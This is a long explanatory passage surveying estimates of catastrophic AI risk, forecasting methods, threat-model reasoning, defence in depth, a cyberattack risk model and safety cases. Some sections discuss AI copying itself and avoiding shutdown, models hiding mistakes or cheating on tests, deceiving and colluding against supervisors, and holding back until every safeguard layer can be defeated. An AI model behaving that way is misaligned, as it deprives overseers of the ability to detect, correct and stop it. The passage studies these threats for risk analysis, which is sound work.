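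Experts are also uncertain about their own forecasts. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the total variation in forecasts across all the panel's questions, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the other half. Choosing the right expert would therefore still leave a lot of uncertainty.

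*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher figures from 272 experts. The study used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. It ran for three rounds in late 2025 and covered 24 kinds of risk. The experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by late 2030 if governments and companies add no new safeguards. The highest figures were 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. With practical, cost-effective safeguards, both fell to about 12%.

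These figures are for 2030, and LEAP's median expert gave at most 1% for that year. Most of the gap comes from the definition of a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues counted an outcome as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable damage to something intangible, such as democracy. A cyberattack that cost more than $100 billion would qualify even if it killed no one.

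The panels still differ when the thresholds are closer. LEAP's experts gave a 62% chance of an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050, and a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, comes by 2031. Multiplying these medians gives a rough estimate of 16% by 2031. The Delphi experts gave a higher figure for just one kind of risk, even though their threshold for deaths was far higher. Saeri and colleagues report means, which a few very high answers can pull up, while LEAP reports medians. The Delphi experts also rated only risks in their own fields, and people may choose to study the risks they find most alarming.

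Adding up the 24 risks would be a mistake because the same event could count under more than one. An attack with an AI-designed virus, for example, could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% (1 − 0.9^18), but with overlapping risks the true total could be far lower. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a total, and they warn that catastrophic outcomes are probably correlated.

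### 241 language models and one answer

Language models' estimates vary much less than experts' estimates. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers in November 2026 how likely future advances in AI are to cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. When 1,321 AI researchers answered the same question in 2023, the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

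The models probably agree because they are repeating published estimates of this risk. The human writing they learn from includes many such estimates, and 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. If the models all learned from much the same text, 241 answers are not much better evidence than a few. Kauk warns that someone who consults several chatbots could come to believe in a consensus that doesn't exist among people.

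Some of the results are harder to explain as models repeating published estimates. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. A typical model gave about 7% at the lowest prices and 13% at the highest. Newer models' estimates were closer together than older models' but no higher on average. Kauk suggests that stronger models may have begun to understand what they can do, but newer models may also just share more training data. A developer could test this by leaving published estimates out of a model's training data and asking it the same question.

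### Researchers and superforecasters before 2026

The researchers' answers come from the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which had 2,778 participants and several versions of the question. For the version that Kauk reused, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority of researchers gave very high figures. Either number could be reported as what the average AI researcher thinks. The question set no date, so the answers cover the whole future.

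The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, allowed much more time for argument. It had 169 participants, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, according to Hadshar, who wrote about the tournament with the Forecasting Research Institute. They worked through four stages and could earn money by persuading one another, but few changed their minds. According to Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%.

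The table lists median estimates from these studies. "Mass death" means that AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years.

| Who answered | Outcome | By | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, 2026 | Mass death | 2100 | 2% (slow progress) or 10% (rapid) |
| AI experts, 2022 | Mass death | 2100 | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Mass death | 2100 | 2.1% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 3% |
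| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | No date | 5% |
| Language models, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | No date | 10% |

LEAP's figure for slow progress is close to what superforecasters said in 2022, and its figure for rapid progress is close to what AI experts said that year. Different people answered, so this may be a coincidence. It could also be that the superforecasters in 2022 were mostly imagining slower AI progress than the experts were.

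### Why 22 people barely changed their minds

To find out why people disagree, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks in April and May 2023, and asked them to work out where they differed. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The concerned group were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. The institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the sceptics' median risk estimate moved from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%.

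The sceptics were only partly responsible for the concerned group's five-point drop. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release.

The organisers considered four explanations for the disagreement. They found moderate evidence against the first, that participants had not engaged properly with the other side. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in 80,000 Hours' *What superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that he saw no evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement. But nobody has tried 1,000 hours, and the organisers had picked these people because they disagreed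 so strongly.

The second explanation was that the groups expected different things to happen in the next few years. To test it, participants looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would substantially change their estimates, that would mostly have an answer by 2030. A good crux needs an answer that would move people and that they think could really happen. The institute illustrates a fairly good one with a concerned participant who starts at 25%. There is a 20% chance of some reassuring event. If it happens, the estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7%. The two possible results average out to the starting point:

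0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

This must be true of any consistent forecaster, because someone who expected the evidence to lower their estimate on average should already have lowered it.

One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown without human help. The sceptics said that such a finding would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%. But they gave it only about a 1% chance, so they didn't expect to change their minds. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

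The sceptics' 1% now looks too low. By December 2026, models could take over a well-secured test network without human help, though that differs from surviving attempts to shut them down in the outside world. A reader of the study also asked how hard the test was meant to be. A model might pass an easy version by renting computers from several cloud companies and restarting its copies there. A harder version could require it to break into secure computing centres and run there.

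Other cruxes mattered mainly to one side. The concerned group would have learned most from progress in alignment research and from whether major powers went to war, which might speed up investment in AI. The sceptics would have learned most from new lethal technologies and from real demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI abilities were not strong cruxes for either group. Both groups would have learned a lot from hearing that people they respected had changed their minds. The organisers think this is probably because such a change would suggest surprising new evidence, rather than because of social pressure.

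The third explanation, that the groups had different expectations about the long term, had more support. Both groups were confident that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100, with the sceptics giving this a 90% chance and the concerned group 88%. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. The groups' estimates were much closer when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes, including the death of half of humanity and a collapse in people's wellbeing. The concerned group put the chance of such an outcome at 40% and the sceptics at 30%.

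Because the question changed both the period and the outcomes, its answers don't show how much each change contributed. The original definition covered only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, in which the population stayed below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. A future in which AI ruled over billions of comfortable people would not have counted. One reader who shared the concerned group's overall worry thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general.

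The last explanation was that the two groups have different worldviews. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to other animals once humans became more capable. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. The sceptics doubted that such arguments were much use for prediction.

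Readers disagreed about how to interpret this last difference. One thought the concerned group needed longer arguments only because they were predicting a break with history, whereas a sceptic can simply point out that no technology has ever killed everyone. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people with good forecasting records is a strong sign that an argument is not good enough. A third pointed out that the concerned group began their summary by saying that many things must go right for humanity to survive, and on that view the optimists rely on the long chain of steps.

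Neither group regarded a low estimate as a reason to relax. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

### How wording changes the answers

People find it very hard to estimate small probabilities. In one of the Forecasting Research Institute's surveys, the median answer for human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people gave a percentage. When people were instead asked for a "1 in X" figure and shown examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. The first answer is 750,000 times the second. The survey changed both the format and the examples, so either could have caused the difference.

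Experts are familiar with probabilities but may still be influenced by the numbers they see. Background reading for the 2022 tournament listed seven earlier estimates of the risk from AI, and four of them were 5%. The AI experts' median estimate for extinction was close to that, at 3%. The list may have influenced them, or they may have agreed with the earlier estimates for good reasons.

Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a March 2026 survey of people who came to hear Nate Soares speak at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. The survey used the question put to researchers in 2023, but told people to assume that AI companies would face little outside interference, and offered ranges instead of asking for a number. Before the talk, the median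 answer was around 50%, ten times the researchers' median. The survey can't show how much of the difference came from the audience having chosen to attend, from advances in AI since 2023, or from the added assumption, which may have pushed answers up.

After about an hour of talk and discussion, the median answer rose to around 70%. The median exaggerates the change because it moved from one range to the next, while the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Among people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. Some of the audience may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, though their answers were anonymous.

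A dispute over LEAP's first survey, in November 2025, was about what the answers meant. Panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and predicted what share of the panel would eventually say each one fitted best. The average expert predicted 23% for rapid progress, which the Forecasting Research Institute initially presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

A critic objected that a share of votes is not a probability. One panellist might be 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose the slow scenario and another might be 99% sure, but both should answer 30%. Similarly, a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean they have a 55% chance of winning. The Forecasting Research Institute changed its wording, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

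The critic also thought the slow scenario was too fast to serve as a minimum, because it included AI that could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. One of LEAP's researchers replied that panellists only had to choose the best match, so the slow option also covered anything slower. Some panellists apparently thought the slow scenario had already happened.

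The correction affects how people can use the 2026 catastrophe estimates, which are 2% by 2100 if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Combining them into one figure requires the probability of each scenario, which the 23% from the first survey doesn't provide.

### Track records

One way to choose between estimates is to compare the forecasters' past accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions that had an answer by the time it was written. Four of them concerned AI progress, which both groups underestimated. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results. MATH, MMLU and QuALITY are tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

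| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the mathematics Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts gave each of the four results at least twice the probability that superforecasters did. The four questions were far from independent, because they all depended on how quickly language models improved. If they amount to a single question, the results favour the experts by a factor of only about two to four, compared with about 65 if the questions were independent and the ratios could be multiplied.

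Experts did worse than superforecasters on climate technology. They expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individually, neither experts nor superforecasters did better than simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend.

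Participants' accuracy on these questions, such as the one about hydrogen prices, had almost no relation to how worried they were about long-term catastrophe. Their scores therefore don't help to decide between 3% and 0.38% as the probability of extinction.

Later results on AI progress support the same conclusion. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it by less, and the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected that AI would not solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar prize each, until about 2054. AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September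 2026. Todd, who had been more optimistic about AI progress than most forecasters, had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

This was not because forecasting in general had got worse. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that professionals' lead over AI systems in a summer 2026 contest was too small to be statistically significant. Yet both human and AI forecasters keep underestimating AI itself. In summer 2026, top forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium problem that year. Skill at predicting elections and prices doesn't seem to carry over fully to AI, even when the questions have clear answers and short deadlines.

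The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares LEAP's forecasts of AI's impact by 2040 with those the same people made nine months earlier. The highest level on its scale, 10, is reserved for changes as large as the rise of humans. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which roughly halved the gap between them.

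Their underestimates of AI progress are a partial reason to raise low estimates of catastrophic risk, because LEAP's experts think rapid progress makes catastrophe several times more likely. But the sceptics in the 2023 collaboration already expected very capable AI this century, and their disagreement was about what it would do. According to Todd, forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output. Someone can therefore be badly wrong about how soon AI will solve hard mathematical problems and still be right that catastrophe is unlikely.

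### Could any track record be long enough?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think nobody can justify a specific probability of extinction from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they consider three ways a forecaster might convince a sceptic.

The forecaster could use induction, generalising from similar cases as insurers do. For AI, people have suggested comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it. They accept that no comparison is perfect and that the difference is one of degree.

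Scientists can deduce the probability of an asteroid impact from a reliable theory, but no such theory covers the unknowns in AI risk, which are technological progress and how people govern it.

The remaining basis for an estimate is subjective judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor read participants' reasons from the 2022 tournament and found mostly speculation that anyone might offer, with no quantitative models behind it. In the same tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at no more than a hundredth of that.

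People often trust a forecaster's subjective judgement because of their record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on elections is little reason to trust a forecaster about AI, just as it wouldn't be a reason to believe one who announced that aliens were about to land. They also argue that it's impossible to tell from an ordinary record whether a forecaster exaggerates small risks.

They imagine two forecasters, F and G, predicting events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both always know these probabilities exactly, but G never gives a figure below 1%. If an event has a one in a million chance, G overstates it by a factor of ten thousand. But G is wrong only about the 1% of events whose true probability is below 1%, and even there the error barely affects G's accuracy score.

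The size of F's advantage depends on the scoring rule. The Brier score is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score uses the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Let ε be G's minimum of 0.01. F's average advantage per forecast is roughly ε² under the logarithmic score and ε³ under the Brier score. Chance makes an average over N forecasts vary by about √(0.1/N). For F's advantage to stand out from that variation, N has to be around 1/ε⁴ (a hundred million forecasts) under the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ (a trillion) under the Brier score.

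These numbers are so large partly because F and G forecast different events, so luck on ordinary questions hides the difference between them. If both answered the same questions, their scores would differ only on the rare events, and about 100,000 questions would be enough. If every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. Around five of those events would happen, whereas G's forecasts would imply ten. Researchers could therefore test whether someone exaggerates small risks in general, but they would still have to assume that someone who judges small risks well in, say, insurance would also judge them well for AI.

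Narayanan and Kapoor also think estimates of AI risk are more likely to be too high than too low, because people who believe AI will be powerful are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score also pushes estimates up. It gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% for something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has good reason to choose a figure at the high end of their range.

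They mention that estimates could also be too low, but set this aside because high estimates are being used to argue for restrictions on AI. That may be a reasonable way to decide who has to prove their case, but it doesn't show whether the estimates are too high or too low. One reader replied that if the forecasts are unreliable, nobody can be confident that the risk is negligible either.

Narayanan and Kapoor thought that anyone who did use these estimates should prefer the superforecasters', because earlier research had found that forecasting experts outperform subject experts. Later results do not support this. On the tournament's first 38 questions, superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate, and on AI progress the subject experts were clearly better. Narayanan and Kapoor were right that forecasts of AI milestones are more useful than forecasts of extinction, because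 milestone forecasts can turn out to be wrong. Forecasters learned that they had underestimated AI only because they had predicted test scores and dates.

### Why give a number at all?

Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, published on Astral Codex Ten, defends giving probabilities for events that can happen only once. He points out that everyone already accepts statements such as "humans probably won't land on Mars before 2050". Someone planning a mission would want to know how unlikely a landing is, and "5%" is more precise than "very unlikely". Percentages distinguish a hundred levels of likelihood, instead of the four or five that vague words allow.

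Another common complaint is that giving an exact figure implies more knowledge than anyone has. Alexander replies that a probability describes how likely each outcome is, not how much evidence supports the estimate, which people can ask about separately. For example, someone should give a 50% chance of heads both to a coin they know is fair and to a coin they know is biased in an unknown direction, even though they know much more about the fair coin.

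Readers therefore can't tell from a single P(doom) how much model uncertainty lies behind it. A range would help, and so would a list of what would change the mind of the person giving the estimate. Participants in the 2023 collaboration tried to write such a list.

Alexander's best evidence for using numerical probabilities is that events good forecasters give a 17% chance happen about 17% of the time. A company that relied on their figures would make better decisions than one that picked numbers at random. But this evidence comes from questions whose outcomes are known. Alexander accepts that people should hold their probabilities about AI more loosely than those about Mars or politics, though he still thinks a number is the best way to express a loosely held opinion. He put the chance of AI destroying humanity before 2100 at 20%.

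Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Alexander that there is nothing wrong in principle with assigning probabilities to unique events. They object to using these particular probabilities in government policy, so the dispute is mainly about how much other people should rely on an estimate such as 20%.

Karger's defence is more modest than Alexander's. He told 80,000 Hours that people who debate AI policy already rely on forecasts, because they assume the risk is large enough to matter, but they seldom say how large. Published estimates give them a common starting point. People can then say they are much less worried than the experts, or that the experts missed something important, even if every group in the survey turns out to be wrong. Karger compares this with economic surveys that have asked forecasters about inflation since the 1960s, which let researchers see how expectations change.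 The comparison is imperfect, because inflation forecasters soon find out whether they were right.

Karger concedes that researchers do not know how to get reliable estimates of very small probabilities, and that the tournament's figures could be too high or too low. He also understands why an official would hesitate to act on a "black box number" from strangers recruited online. He says that analysts who can explain which mechanisms matter are easier to rely on, and that the forecasting tournaments that made superforecasters famous measured accuracy but not the quality of the explanations.

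## How do analysts reason through a threat scenario they may have wrong?

An analyst who doubts a threat model can still use it to decide what to look for and what to protect. In March 2026, Irving recommended this approach to loss of control, telling The Cognitive Revolution that people should keep their model uncertainty and "think through the details despite that". At the time, two AISI teams were studying what makes AI models behave strangely. One tried to provoke bad behaviour, and the other used statistics to find which conditions make it more common. Their results would be useful to people whether or not they think a catastrophe is likely.

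Irving did not set out a procedure, but an analyst could follow his advice in five steps:

1. Assume for now that the threat model is right.
2. List what must hold for the harm to happen.
3. Ask what people would see if each item on the list were true, and what they would see if it were false.
4. Find measures that would help under several threat models.
5. Look for evidence that would separate the models.

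In one threat model, safety training stops working as AI systems become more capable. This ends in catastrophe only if a more capable system behaves badly in situations its training did not cover, its developers fail to notice in time, the system can reach something dangerous, and people then cannot stop it.

Testers can already look for the first of these conditions by giving models unfamiliar tasks, but they can't yet test whether people could stop a system far more capable than any that exists. Listing the conditions shows which parts of the threat model have evidence and which are still assumptions. It also helps people who disagree about the conclusion find the condition they disagree about.

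The fourth step needs rival threat models. In one, safety training works well, but someone steals the model and retrains it to do harm. In another, an agent behaves well at first but drifts into bad behaviour over several weeks. The table gives a rough judgement of how much four measures would help in each case.

| Measure | Training stops working | Thief retrains a model | Agent drifts |
|---|---|---|---|
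| More safety training of the same kind | Little | Little | Some |
| Better protection against theft | None | A lot | None |
| Limits on what the developer's system can reach | A lot | None | A lot |
| Repairing the software that society depends on | Some | Some | Some |

Each of these entries is debatable, but the table shows why an analyst can recommend some measures without knowing which threat model is right. Software repairs help against all three threats, though they are not the best answer to any of them. Limits on access help against two, but do nothing once a thief is running the model on other computers.

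For the last step, a developer could train a model to stop some kinds of bad behaviour, leave other kinds out of the training, and see whether the untrained kinds decline too. If they do, the training has carried over to new situations. The experiment would still use a model that people can check, so it could not settle what happens with systems that people can't check.

### Updating on a warning sign

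Evidence separates two threat models when it is more likely under one than under the other. Suppose an analyst gives a 50% credence to the claim that safety training generalises. Testers then see a warning sign, such as a model hiding a mistake on an unfamiliar task. The analyst thinks there was a 20% chance of seeing this if training generalises, since even good training leaves some faults, and a 60% chance if it does not. Let G be the claim that training generalises and W the warning sign. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

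P(G | W) = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.1 / 0.4 = 25%.

In other words, out of 100 such cases, training generalises in 50. The sign appears in 10 of those and in 30 of the other 50, so training generalises in 10 of the 40 cases with the sign.

If the testers had looked and found no sign, the credence would have risen to about 67%. Analysts will therefore end up too pessimistic if they revise their estimates only after bad news, and too optimistic if they explain away every warning.

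The size of the change depends on the ratio between 60% and 20%. If the sign had a 50% chance of appearing even when training generalises, seeing it would lower the credence only to about 45%. People often disagree because they estimate these probabilities differently. Two researchers can watch the same model cheat on the same test and draw different conclusions, because one thinks a well-trained model would hardly ever do this and the other thinks it would do it quite often.

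A second warning sign of the same strength would lower the credence from 25% to 10%, provided it was independent of the first. If both signs came from the same badly designed test, the second would add little or nothing.

The revised credence also changes the estimated risk of catastrophe. If that risk is 2% when training generalises and 60% when it does not, the overall estimate rises from 31% to 45.5% after the first warning sign.

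Bayes' rule can only move credence between the models on the analyst's list. Suppose the analyst had given 40% to each of the two original models and 20% to a third, in which an AI's behaviour depends mostly on how testers word the task. If the warning sign has a 90% chance of appearing under the third model, seeing it changes the three credences to 16%, 48% and 36%, with the third model gaining the most. An analyst who had left out the third model would have become 75% confident that training does not generalise, and the calculation would not have revealed the omission.

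### When every safeguard fails at once

Most plans for advanced AI rely on several layers of protection, so that if one fails, another can still prevent the harm. Engineers call this defence in depth. If three layers each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all three fail at once 0.1% of the time (0.1³).

Now suppose there is also a 5% chance of a common cause that defeats all three layers. The chance that they all fail becomes

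0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 5.1%,

which is about fifty times higher. Adding a fourth layer with the same weakness lowers it only to about 5.01%. Halving the chance of the common cause lowers it to about 2.6%, so looking for shared weaknesses would be a much better use of effort than adding another layer.

Dung and Mai (2025) give a more extreme example in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, with ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures were independent, all ten would fail together once in ten billion times. If the techniques always failed in the same conditions, they would all fail together 10% of the time, and nine of them would add no protection.

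Irving's worry about training bad behaviour away also leads him to expect correlated failures. He told The Cognitive Revolution that the faults are mostly unrelated at first, but that the ones that survive training end up correlated.

For example, suppose a model starts with 1,000 faults, and three detection methods each miss a random 10% of them, independently of one another. On average, only one fault escapes all three. If developers remove every fault they find, the model is far safer, but all three methods miss the fault that remains, even though they were independent at the start. A monitor that watches the finished system for the same signs would miss it too.

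Irving doubted that the developers' current plan for loss of control could achieve more than "a couple of nines", or roughly 99% reliability. If there is a 5% chance that a common cause makes every layer of protection fail together, reliability cannot exceed 95%, however many layers there are.

Dung and Mai looked for shared weaknesses by checking seven alignment techniques against seven conditions under which a technique might fail. The conditions include a sudden jump in AI capability, models that learn to deceive early in training, and AI systems that cooperate against their supervisors. Three of the techniques are cheap and fit easily into current training methods. One trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, another on a different AI's ratings, and the third on supervision from a weaker system. The first might fail under five of the seven conditions, and the other two under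 the same five plus one more.

Six of the seven techniques could fail if models generalise from their training in dangerous ways. The exception is a proposal to build AI that explains and predicts things without pursuing goals. Dung and Mai expect such a system to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so companies would have a strong incentive not to use it. They therefore argue that a technique with unusual weaknesses can be more valuable than a somewhat more reliable one that fails in the same conditions as the other techniques.

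The comparison can't show how often the techniques would fail together, because two techniques might both be vulnerable to deception and still fail on different occasions. Some of the judgements are also uncertain. Dung and Mai's summary table lists no weakness to deception or collusion for one technique, in which a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AI systems, but their discussion says it may be prone to both. They describe the analysis as exploratory, and its best-supported finding is probably that the cheapest techniques share many weaknesses.

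Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Irving, raised an objection he had heard from others. An AI model that is brilliant at one task can be poor at a similar one, so it seems odd to expect it to break through every layer of protection at once.

Irving replied that models now perform consistently on tasks they could do only patchily five years ago. As in his comparison with Go players, a future model could defeat each safeguard even with its weakest relevant skill.

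This answers the objection for a model that is already far ahead of its safeguards. It is less convincing for the earlier period, when a model with uneven abilities should defeat some layers and be caught by others, which would warn people. Labenz pointed out that this warning would come unless the model held back until it could defeat every layer, or people saw the early failures and ignored them. Irving would not go through such a scenario in detail because some of AISI's modelling is not public, so outsiders can't check how the institute thinks the layers would fail.

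Uneven abilities also have no bearing on the shared blind spot left by training, because a model does not have to be good at everything to have a fault that no method can detect.

### A numerical model of AI-enabled cyberattack

In December 2025 Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, worked through nine cyberattack scenarios with numbers. The scenarios range from an amateur who diverts a company's payments by email to a state that steals weapons designs. In each one, the expected loss per year is

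number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

If AI doubled all four factors, the loss would rise sixteenfold.

To estimate an attack's chance of success, Murray and colleagues divide it into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that groups attackers' methods under 14 aims, such as getting into a network or avoiding detection. Every step in a scenario must succeed, so the model multiplies the probabilities that each step will work if the one before it did.

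The team first estimated losses in a world where attackers get no real help from AI, using past cases and data from police, governments and security companies. They then asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve increasingly hard problems on one of two hacking tests. This links a measurable test score to an amount of harm, which is what a government cares about. The link relies on judgement because no data connect the two.

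Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the team approached provided the judgements. They worked on one scenario, in which criminals lock a smaller company's data and demand a ransom. For each factor and level of AI ability, each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. Each expert gave about 50 sets of answers. Superforecasters then led a discussion of the differences, and the experts answered again.

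A computer program combined the answers by picking one expert at random, drawing a value for every factor from that expert's range, multiplying the values, and repeating these steps many times. This produced a spread of possible losses instead of a single figure.

Each draw used only one expert, which preserves the correlation between that expert's answers and affects the average. Suppose one expert thinks AI changes none of the four factors and another thinks it triples all of them. Their estimates of the total loss are 1 and 81 times the original, which average 41. If the program picked an expert separately for each factor, the average would be only 16, because most draws would mix the two views.

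The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the amount of damage, than about the chance that a step succeeds. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 1, while a number of attackers has no upper limit. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the imagined AI became more capable. For the most capable AI, a few very high values raised the average increase in risk above most of the individual results.

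The experts also differed in how well they judged their own uncertainty. Someone whose best guess is far from everyone else's has reason to give a wide range. Murray and colleagues scored how closely each expert followed this pattern, from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect match. Scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38. A low score doesn't prove an expert wrong, since the whole group could have been far from the truth. But one expert's figure for attacks with AI was a third of the figure for attacks without it, apparently because the expert overlooked the starting value.

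For the other eight scenarios, the team estimated the effect of AI using a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, instead of human experts. They asked it to play five invented cybersecurity specialists, and one human expert reviewed the answers. In the ransom scenario, which people had also estimated, the model's probabilities were within 6% of theirs on average. But its quantities were up to 70% lower, and the human estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large as the model's. In two scenarios, the results implied that the AI of late 2025 made attacks less harmful. Murray and colleagues think this was partly because the model often gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which removed the high values and lowered the average. They advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

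The spread of results covers only parameter uncertainty, because the model's structure stays the same in every repetition. The model assumes that defenders do not respond to the new attacks, that each step either works or fails completely, and that attackers always have full use of the AI. Murray and colleagues discuss these simplifications and say that a wholly new kind of attack would require a different method.

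The analysts favoured attacks that have often happened before, which adds further model uncertainty. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that some scenarios deserve more priority than others, and gives the usual formula for expected loss, the probability of an event multiplied by the average loss if it happens. A 50% chance of losing $1 billion and a one in 1,000 chance of losing $500 billion both have an expected loss of $500 million. A selection based on past attacks would probably include the first and miss the second.

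The model's main use may be to help experts locate their disagreements, much as forecasters did when they looked for cruxes. Two experts who disagree about the total can find that they agree about the chance of success but not about how many new criminals AI will attract. They can then look for evidence about that number.

### Arguments that invite attack

A developer can use a safety case to try to show that a harm won't happen, instead of asking how it could. Others can then challenge each claim in the argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965 and reports that the car, healthcare and high-rise construction industries have since adopted them.

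A safety case applies to a particular use in a particular setting. An argument that a model is safe as a chatbot doesn't cover the same model when it can run programs and use a company's passwords.

The simplest argument that an AI model is safe is that it is too weak to cause the harm. This argument stops working as models improve, and the developer then has to argue that safeguards would hold even if the model tried to cause harm, or that it would not try. In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving wrote that he spent most of his time at the institute on safety cases for loss of control. He was mapping which arguments could work for which techniques, from models too weak to do severe damage up to those strong enough for misalignment to matter. He thought every existing technique still had important conceptual or experimental milestones to reach before anyone could rely on it. This kind of map is useful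 even to someone who doubts the threat model, because it shows what developers would have to prove and when.

Reviewers use the term "defeater" for a possible reason an argument could fail. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a worked safety case with a table of defeaters, some of which are still open. One is that an AI might use strategies no human would think of, so comparing it with human ability could understate the danger. Another is that nobody had derived the main claim's target of 1 in 10,000 or assessed how confident a reader should be in it.

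The worked case builds on an earlier one from Google DeepMind that relied on the model being unable to cause harm. Many of the defeaters would invalidate that argument if it stood by itself. They matter less in the newer version, which also relies on the company's control measures. This is an advantage unless the control measures also depend on the tests having measured the model's abilities correctly.

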